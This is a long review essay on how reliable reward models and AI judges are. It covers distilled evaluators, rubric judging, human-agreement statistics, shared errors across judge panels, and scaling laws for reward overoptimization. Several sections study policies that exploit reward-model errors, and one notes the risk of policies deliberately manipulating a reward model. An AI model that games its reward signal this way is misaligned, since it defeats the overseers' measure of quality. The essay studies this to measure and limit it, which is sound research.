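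The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large scores, which noisy labels can otherwise inflate. They tested reward models with and without the penalty by using them to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, the model trained without the penalty did worse, eventually falling below random choice, while the model trained with it improved and then leveled off.

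Training on a total of 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages, raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, with gains of 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. Small changes in the training setup made a large difference. Cutting passages only at the ends of sentences reduced the overall gain to 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues think cutting them anywhere works better because it puts neighboring stretches of the same page in one batch, which makes the wrong continuations harder to rule out. Reducing the batch from 32 passages to 8 lowered the gain to 1.0 points.

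These are peak gains over an untrained starting point. A raw Llama network with a randomly initialized output layer scored about 26% on RewardBench 2, roughly what guessing would give. The final scores were 33.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, 36.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, 46.2 for Qwen2.5 3B and 57.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. Skywork's reward model on a Llama 3.2 3B base scored 74.7. The method works on several bases, but the gap between the two 3-billion-parameter models was larger than the gain from training on web text. The Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned, so that gap includes the effect of post-training.

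Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to solve competition mathematics problems, using different reward models to score its answers. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with their 7-billion-parameter reward model and to 43.9% with Skywork's smaller one. It rose to 39.9% with an untrained copy of their model, whose output layer was still random. So only about 2 of the 15 points gained with their trained model can come from what it learned from web text.

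Web text was more useful as preparation for ordinary preference training. When trained on the same curated comparisons, raw Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the copy already trained on web text gained 10.4, and Meta's instruction-tuned version gained 13.1. So training on 7,000 unlabeled passages produced more than half of the extra gain over the raw model that instruction tuning did.

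The improvement on safety questions is the most informative result for the larger dispute. Like the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on votes about mathematics, this one must have drawn on something already in the network. It did so without any human votes, so signals other than human preferences can also select what a reward model draws on.

### Three thousand examples, then a plateau

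A third approach changes how an AI judge reaches its verdict. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, gave the judge a rubric, a short list of criteria written for the particular request and answers. When Qwen3 8B compared two summaries of a company's business without a rubric, it preferred a long, heavily formatted one and overlooked that the text broke off mid-sentence. With a rubric that required a complete answer without unrequested headings, the same model chose the short, complete summary.

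To produce training examples, a large teacher model assessed each of two answers on the qualities relevant to the request, quoting passages as evidence. It then compared its assessments and wrote a rubric explaining why one answer was better. The researchers discarded a rubric if a model following it failed to choose the labeled winner. They used 3,000 of these examples to train one small model to write rubrics and 3,000 more to train another to judge answers by them.

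The scores are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. Qwen3 8B scored 76.4 when judging without a rubric, 79.0 with rubrics from a model whose teacher had skipped the comparison step, and 85.8 with the full method. The judge was untrained in all three cases, and training it raised the score to 87.0. With Qwen3 14B, the full method scored 87.6 with an untrained judge and 88.3 with a trained one. A better procedure thus added more than 9 points at a fixed size, while a model nearly twice as large added between 1 and 2.

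More training examples soon made little difference. The rubric writer reached 85.6 after 1,000 examples and only 86.0 after 12,000. The judge improved up to 3,000 examples and then stayed level through 20,000. Liu, Yan and colleagues interpret this as data efficiency, because an explicit rubric leaves the judge with a much simpler task to learn.

That explanation is plausible, but it also implies a limit to how much more examples can help. If a few thousand examples teach the judge a procedure, any errors that remain after it has learned the procedure must have another cause. The judge may not know whether a claim is true, and a rubric that demands accuracy doesn't supply that knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model did better with the same number of examples, so the 8-billion-parameter model had not reached the highest score the benchmarks allow. The teacher could also be the limit, since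 the researchers tried only one. Repeating the data curve with a larger judge, and then with a stronger teacher, would show which change raises the plateau.

On the same three benchmarks, Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8, close to the 87.0 that CDRRM reached with a completely different method. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same pairs as Skywork's Qwen3 model, averaged 91.9. These results hint that Qwen3 8B may have a limit of its own in the mid-80s, perhaps because of its post-training, as *Nemotron-Cascade* suggests. The comparison between Skywork and CDRRM is loose, though, because the two teams' published RMB scores for INF-ORM are 70.5 and 78.3, so they can't have measured everything the same way.

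### How much the small models owe to large ones

The main objection to this argument is that a small distilled evaluator may still depend indirectly on large-scale pretraining, through the larger models that supplied its labels.

CDRRM relied on such a teacher, Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, to analyze the answers, write the rubrics and supply the judge's training verdicts with their justifications. Only the labels that the researchers used to check the rubrics came from another source, existing public datasets. Skywork's teachers at first included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as judges. It later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, all with web search. Its human annotators could also consult large models. Fan and colleagues used no teacher for their labels, and their evaluators were by far the weakest of the three groups. The small base models may also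 have learned from larger ones before the researchers downloaded them, and none of the three studies measures that contribution.

Skywork's experiments show that its teacher models alone do not explain its results. Without human guidance, judges and reward models averaged about 74 on six benchmarks, compared with 83 for the full method. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also had different annotators relabel the human-checked pairs. AI judges working alone matched the existing labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-checked examples in the prompt, they matched 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The existing labels came from people using AI tools, which favors methods that combine the two, but the same judges did far better once they had human examples.

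A more direct reply to the objection is that the teachers already exist and would remain available if new training runs were halted. Several that Skywork used, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, are open models that anyone with enough hardware can keep running. Developers have also not yet got all they can from them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues lacked the resources to run the latest reasoning models over their whole dataset, and CDRRM's results come from a single teacher and 6,000 examples. A developer could improve on both without pretraining a new model.

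Copying a teacher has a limit, however, because the student learns any mistake the teacher makes consistently. Training on many labels can average out only the scattered mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their students with the combined votes of all the models that had labeled their data, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost matched that score, and an experimental version that also trained on reversed pairs from the discarded pool reached 88.6.

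That version beat its combined teachers on five benchmarks, most of which involve subjective preferences, style or safety. It lost on the two that test for correct answers, scoring 87.2 against 89.6 on one and 83.4 against 87.8 on JudgeBench. Human guidance let a small model overtake its larger teachers where human preference defines the right answer, but not where the answer depends on knowledge or calculation, which fits the case for pretraining.

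To train a model that judges correctness better than its teacher, a developer needs information the teacher lacks, such as the output of a program or a page from a search engine. Skywork's protocol used both, but the researchers didn't measure their effect separately from that of the chatbots the annotators also consulted. A label based on running the code can be right even when every available teacher is wrong, and developers can collect more such labels without new pretraining, as long as a test or a source can settle the question.

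## The case that human disagreement sets the limit

No test can settle which of two condolence letters is better the way running a program can settle whether code works. If 60% of people prefer the first letter, an evaluator can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 60% of the time, by picking that letter. Neither a larger base model nor cleaner labels can raise that figure, because the other 40% really do prefer the second letter. On the third view, much of what developers ask evaluators to judge is like this, and the better evaluators are already close to the limit. Wang and colleagues' results fit this view, since millions of extra forum votes didn't help on subjective pairs at any model size.

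The study that popularized AI judges suggests they may have little room to improve. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from website visitors, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

The experts agreed with one another on 81% of first-turn comparisons, but a judge that sides with the majority can agree with them more often than that. If the experts had split to the same degree on every comparison, about 89% of them would have been in the majority each time, and a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with a randomly chosen expert 89% of the time. If they had instead been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, no judge could have exceeded 81%. The real limit was somewhere between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% was at most about four points below it.

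### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will agree fairly often by luck, especially if both give most answers the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

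Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers right or wrong and agree on 86 of them. If each marks half the answers as right, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.72. If each marks 90 answers as right, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance, and kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Kappa is lower in the second case, despite the same rate of agreement, because graders who mark nearly every answer as right would agree on most of them by chance.

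### Fifty-four judges and three annotators

The best evidence that AI judges have reached human levels of agreement comes from Nvidia's *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 1,994 answers that language models had written to questions about encyclopedia articles, technical manuals, company documents and similar material. Three expert annotators and 54 AI judges scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801.

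To reach the top tier, judges had to pass two tests. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges passed. The second compared each judge's average kappa with the annotators to the annotators' kappas with each other. Twenty-three judges were within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were more than one standard deviation above it. These 27 judges had kappas from 0.753 to 0.813. The cutoff is a bit arbitrary, because three annotators form only three pairs, too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

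The ranking does not follow model size. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with the annotators, 0.880, while Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times as large, reached 0.862. Qwen3 4B reached 0.818, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-5-chat at 0.809, though both missed the top tier on kappa. Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than parameter count. They didn't vary the training themselves, but one pair of models in their results supports this conclusion. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, had a kappa of 0.756, against 0.798 for Meta's own version.

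Within a model family, though, size made a large difference, as the kappas below show.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 (1B) | 0.686 (12B) | 0.812 (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.532 (7B) | 0.753 (32B) | 0.785 (72B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.730 (8B) | 0.798 (70B) | 0.790 (405B) |

No open model with fewer than 12 billion parameters reached the top tier. Larger models did better until they approached the annotators' 0.801, and then the gains stopped, at least in the only family with a model large enough to test this. The third view predicts this pattern. Size still mattered, because it brought the judges up to the human level.

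Han and colleagues leave open whether the four judges that agreed unusually well with the annotators are more reliable than any single person, or whether they ignore the considerations on which people reasonably differ. Either way, the highest kappa was only 0.012 above the human average.

### Does an answer key make judging too easy?

One objection is that these judges were given the right answer. They had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing, which takes reading comprehension but little knowledge. The gains from size may have stopped because the task was too easy for larger models to do any better.

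A reference answer makes judging much easier. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. With a reference, a small model can also judge about as well as a much larger one. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Mistral 7B reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when grading Llama 3.1 70B's answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.74 when grading the same answers, which were its own.

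Knowledge can even lower a judge's agreement with humans. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), models judged whether answers to factual questions contained the reference answer. On one dataset, GPT-4's kappa with human annotators was 0.627, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5 reached 0.726. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725. Something similar might explain why gpt-5-chat did worse than much smaller models in *Judge's Verdict*, though nobody has tested that.

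Verga and colleagues proposed replacing the single large judge with a panel of three smaller ones from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of factual questions, with kappas of 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867 against 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. Its ranking of chatbots also correlated more closely with that of Chatbot Arena's visitors (0.917 against 0.817), and it cost less than a seventh as much to run.

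Two months later, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) seemed to find the opposite. It tested 13 judges on trivia questions with reference answers, and only Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo agreed closely with people. The paper measured agreement with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, scaled to 100. Human annotators scored 96 against their own majority vote. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 88, and Llama 3 8B scored only 59.

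Much of the conflict arises because the teams meant different things by "small model". Command R has 35 billion parameters, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of the other two panelists. Nearly all of the weaker judges that Thakur and colleagues tested had 13 billion or fewer. Both results fit *Judge's Verdict*, where judges needed at least 12 billion parameters to match people but gained little from having hundreds of billions.

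The two teams also wanted their judges to do different things. When Thakur and colleagues used their judges to rank nine models, Mistral 7B's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, despite a pi of only 66. A simple program that checked whether the reference appeared in the answer matched the human ranking equally well. A judge that is too strict with every model can still rank them correctly, so a judge can be less accurate if it is used to rank models than if each verdict has to be right.

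The trivia results count against the third view. The annotators hardly disagreed, so human disagreement can't have been what limited the judges' reliability.

### Judging without an answer key

A fairer test of the ceiling would use judgments that have no reference answer, and several recent studies report agreement on such tasks. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an AI judge and a human expert classified what happened to a model's claim after a user objected to it. Their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. Some of the disagreement came from the categories, which separated claims the model kept from claims it modified, and claims it abandoned from claims it replaced. Merging each pair raised agreement to 0.67. The ceiling therefore depends partly on how the question is framed, and researchers can sometimes raise it without changing the model by asking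 a clearer question.

In other studies, AI judges fell well short of people who agreed with one another. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five gave the same label about a quarter of the time. The AI judge did better the more the people agreed, as the third view predicts. But even where all five agreed, the judge's agreement with them was only 0.63 on a graded scale, though it was 0.93 with just two labels to choose from. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses almost identically, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The researchers concluded that human inconsistency was unlikely to explain the gap between these ratings and those of two AI judges run on local hardware.

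These results suggest that a judge can reach the limit set by human disagreement on a task where people disagree a good deal, while other judges are still below that limit on tasks where people agree. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless a judge's agreement is reported alongside the human figure. A kappa of 0.52 was about as good as anyone could expect in the study of disputed claims, but it would have been very poor on the trivia questions.

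### When judges agree with each other

An AI judge could also match human levels of agreement while following standards that people don't share. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, looked for this in freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 read the facts of each case and wrote an assessment of whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how fully each step of the reasoning covered what the court had considered. The students rated assessments of 22 cases.

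The AI judges agreed with one another far more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were following a pattern common to the models rather than human judgment, and they warn against substituting such judges for people.

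That may be right, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The students gave nearly everything high marks, like the second pair of graders in the kappa example, so being within one point of each other 87% of the time does little to raise their alpha. The students and the judges also scored conciseness, and there the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did. The two groups also agreed on the ranking of the three prompts that the researchers tried on GPT-5.4.

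Ratings this noisy also limit how well any judge could match them. If the judges and the students were responding to exactly the same quality in the assessments, the usual statistical correction for noise would predict a correlation of about 0.31 between one judge and the students' average. The three judges' actual correlations averaged 0.24. This calculation is rough because it treats alpha as a measure of reliability and rests on few cases. But noise could explain most of the weakness in the correlations, so they don't show by themselves that the judges applied a different standard from the students.

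Studies of larger panels give firmer evidence that judges share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The researchers estimate that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

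A defender of the ceiling could reply that people were split on many of these "errors", and that the judges all sided with a large minority. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, could test this because 100 people had labeled each item in their data. If people split 60, 30 and 10 across three labels, a good panel of judges would split about the same way. They measured how far the votes of 32 AI judges were from the human shares, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would have come equally close.

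On three datasets of the same kind as in the nine-judge study, the panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers projected that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than four. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 judges was equivalent to 1.5 people. The judges' ratings had converged without matching the spread of human opinion.

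Choosing panelists for their differences helps a little. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with judges that ranked 15th or lower individually. With the right replacements, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the split of votes came closer to the split among humans on every dataset. The strongest judges made many of the same mistakes, so removing one did little harm. This may be part of why a panel of judges from three companies worked well for Verga and colleagues, and it suggests that a panel of thirty wouldn't have worked much better.

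Shared errors also undermine the common shortcut of checking one AI judge against another. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested judges for a program that coaches dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, they couldn't distinguish two locally run judges' rankings of the responses from those of commercial judges. No dental hygienist had graded the responses, and the researchers acknowledge that judges with a common bias could agree and all be wrong.

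The ceiling therefore applies to a narrower task than the third view suggests. The best judges may be about as good as possible at picking the answer most people prefer, but they are much worse at indicating how divided people are. This matters to a developer who wants a model to treat a contested question as contested. Li and colleagues' judges each gave a single label, so a judge that estimated percentages directly might do better. The study also did not test whether larger models or more varied preference data would help.

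### Whose judgment counts

All of these studies compare evaluators with the judgments people actually gave. The dispute over Barnett's claims about GPT-4 was partly about whether that is the right standard, because the participants often meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what ordinary people say when asked what they value or which outcome is better. Yudkowsky had long been concerned with a more demanding standard he called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer.

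Asking GPT-4 or a passerby can produce a fair answer by the first standard. Meeting the second may require working out new moral arguments about situations nobody has faced. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that labeled examples can't fully convey what "good" means, since people haven't yet imagined most of the borderline cases. Barnett accepted that the most ambitious kind of AI would need to meet the second standard, but he thought the first would be enough for a system with a limited job, such as finding a cure for cancer without harming the patients.

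If the target is what people would endorse on reflection, disagreement among ordinary raters no longer sets a limit. Some of that disagreement would disappear once people had checked the facts and heard the other side. An evaluator that predicted their eventual judgment could be right when the majority was wrong, but a benchmark that measures agreement with raters would count its answer as an error. In a small example of the difference checking makes, Skywork's annotators produced labels that improved a reward model much more when they could use search engines and AI assistants.

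Looking things up is a modest form of reflection, and it helps most when there is a fact to find. On moral questions, further thought might leave people just as divided, or more so. Researchers could study this by asking people for a verdict, giving them time and the best arguments on each side, and asking again. If an evaluator's verdicts matched people's second answers better than their first, its disagreements with ordinary raters would partly reflect better judgment. Researchers could then repeat the test with larger base models and with better preference data to see which brings evaluators closer to considered opinion.

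## How far size and data each protect against overoptimization

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed sets of answers, which were not optimized against the evaluator. Gao and colleagues used their gold evaluator and proxies to measure how far answers can be optimized against a reward model before their true quality falls, and whether a larger reward model or more preference data raises that limit.

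In their main experiment, they varied only the proxy's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the policy at 1.2 billion. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero, so any positive score is an improvement over that policy.

### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and R the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

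Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are fitted to each proxy. Roughly, a measures how much optimization helps, and b measures how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then drew 60,000, and the gold scores followed the curve they had predicted.

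The best-of-n formula also gives the point where overoptimization begins. Multiplied out, it is R = a·d − b·d², with slope a − 2b·d. The slope reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the peak score. The table applies this to two hypothetical proxies, both with a = 1.

| | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 25 nats |
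| Samples needed to reach it | about 1,400 | about 200 billion |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A developer using best-of-n could never get the full benefit of the better proxy, because that would take 200 billion answers to one question. At 1,400 samples, the better proxy would give a gold score of 1.875, which is 50% higher than the weaker proxy's rather than double.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, so its peak matters more in practice. The same method puts that peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b·exp(a/b − 1). Because b appears inside the exponential, small changes in b can change the peak score substantially. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79, about a third.

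### What a larger reward model changes

Under both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with size, but in reinforcement learning it was nearly the same for every proxy, so almost all the benefit of size there came from the decrease in b.

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation of what b measures. Suppose a proxy's score were true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Choosing high scores would then select partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the errors had half the variance of true quality, two thirds of the apparent gain would be real. True quality would rise less than the score, but it would never fall.

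Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the text the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to errors of this kind, and interpret its decline with reward model size as a sign that larger models are more robust.

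This is good evidence for the first view, that reliability comes from the pretrained model, because the proxies had the same labels and the larger ones withstood more optimization. But the trend is logarithmic, so each doubling in size brings about the same gain while adding twice as many parameters as the one before, and the experiment's thousandfold range covers only about ten doublings. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, since b would eventually reach zero and no policy could exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

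A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The more capable policy therefore did not need a more capable reward model to limit overoptimization, though the experiment compared only two policy sizes and involved no deliberate manipulation.

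Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula is not firmly established. The smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation of why size helps.

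When training recipes differ, a reward model's size is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs in which one answer was good and the other exploited a known weakness of reward models. On average, the models preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model, which benefited from Skywork's curated data. When the bad answer had been stripped of its hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so 40% of the time. The test used fixed pairs, so it doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody had listed, which a policy would search for during training.

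### What more comparisons change

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. With more, they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster, as the first view predicts. But larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. The researchers note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be specific to their setup.

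Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The repeated passes did not change the gold score after optimization.

More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients a and b followed less clean trends with data than with model size. The researchers suspected, on evidence they describe as weak, that only the loss on held-out pairs matters. A small reward model trained on many comparisons would then be as robust as a large one trained on few, provided both reached the same loss. If they are right, a developer could substitute data for size wherever more data still lowered the loss.

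Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, later trained five reward models that differed only in random seed, with the same size and data. The one with the highest held-out penalty did not overoptimize, while others with lower penalties did. The held-out penalty evidently can't be used to identify the most robust of several similar models, though the differences in penalty were small and the hypothesis might still hold for larger ones.

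Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Once the policy has moved, people label its latest answers, and the developer trains a new reward model on them before continuing. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if the total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a new reward model as good as the last. Each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k stages together give

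R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The additional gain is b·d·log k. For the imaginary proxy with a = 1 and b = 0.5, four stages would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.36 to 3.24. A proxy with a larger b gains more, so fresh labels would help most where the reward model is least robust. A developer could collect these labels without new pretraining.

That calculation is probably too optimistic. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Splitting the path into short stages relies on that part of the curve. They did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become short enough.

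### The square-root-logarithmic law

Aouad and colleagues tried to determine how the gold score changes with the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues could not establish. Using a simplified model of the problem, they predicted that the highest gold score a developer can reach grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of the pool is relevant. The policy receives M labeled comparisons and then picks a relevant response.

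M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other responses, so picking one of those gives an average reward. To do better than average, the policy has to pick a response that appeared in a comparison, and about 2pM of these are relevant. Even if their rewards were known exactly, the policy could do no better than the best of them.

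The remaining step is to find how good the best of N normal draws can be. Call its margin over the average Z, and take any positive number t. The exponential of t·Z is one of the N exponentials for the individual draws, so it can't exceed their sum. Each of those exponentials averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the exponential of t·Z averages at most N·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t then gives

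average Z ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). The best draw therefore improves very slowly as the number of draws increases.

A limit of K nats on how far the policy may move gives a similar bound, with K in place of log N. Putting the two together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The extra 1 accounts for the option of falling back on an average response. More labels can't raise the bound if K is smaller than the logarithm, and more optimization can't raise it if the logarithm is smaller. A developer who collects ten times as much data can usefully let the policy move about 2.3 nats further, because the natural log of 10 is about 2.3.

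Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can come close to this limit. One way is to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, a developer could rank 774 responses this way. When both M and K are large, the limit is at most about √2 times the gain from this method.

Random errors in the labels don't lower the upper bound, and with enough comparisons they average out.

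The table shows how slowly √(log M) grows.

| Comparisons (M) | √(log M) |
|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 |
| 30,000 | 3.21 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 |
| 3 million | 3.86 |
| 63 billion | 4.99 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises this term by about 9%. The extra labels would cost between $270,000 and $1.9 million at the 10 to 70 cents a pair that Skywork paid. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the term by 40%, and raising it by another 40% would take 63 billion comparisons.

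### Testing the law

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3% and a line in M 57.1%.

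The data therefore rule out anything like steady growth, but for the smallest proxy they can't distinguish √(log M) from log M. With randomly corrupted labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives.

The law's close fit is a little surprising, because in the theory a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so all the improvement in the experiment came from generalization. The theory accounts for generalization only through p, a rough measure of how far data about one prompt helps with another. The formula has no term for the network, so it can't predict what a better pretrained model would add.

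The experiments also don't show whether increasing proxy size or adding data helps more. Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate line for each proxy size, and their statistics measure how well each line fits the data. Two lines can fit equally well even if one is far above the other. To tell which helps more, one would need to analyze the heights and slopes of the lines together and work out how many extra comparisons the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy needs to match the 4-billion-parameter one. The law doesn't specify how the height or slope should change with proxy size.

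The fits hint at how size and data interact. From the 0.6- to the 4-billion-parameter proxy, the share of variation explained by a line in M drops from 57% to 48%, and by a line in √M from 80% to 72%. These drops suggest that the larger proxy's curve bends more sharply, with more of its improvement coming from the first few thousand comparisons. This would make sense if the larger network could already make most of the useful distinctions and needed few labels to select them. Noisier measurements could also lower these figures, but they wouldn't explain why √(log M) fit more clearly better than log M at the larger sizes.

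The law describes adding more labels of the same kind. Skywork's largest gains came from correcting labels at a fixed model size, which the law does not cover.

### Several reward models instead of a larger one

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their errors differ, an answer that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues proposed ensembles partly because they only require fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times, while a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model.

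They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 2.5 to 2. The second also ranks higher with the disagreement penalty. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, and subtracting half of that from its average leaves 1, while the second answer has no variance and stays at 2.5.

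Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of five 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest-score and disagreement rules prevented overoptimization entirely in these runs, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy.

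In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the rest without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which constrained the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower.

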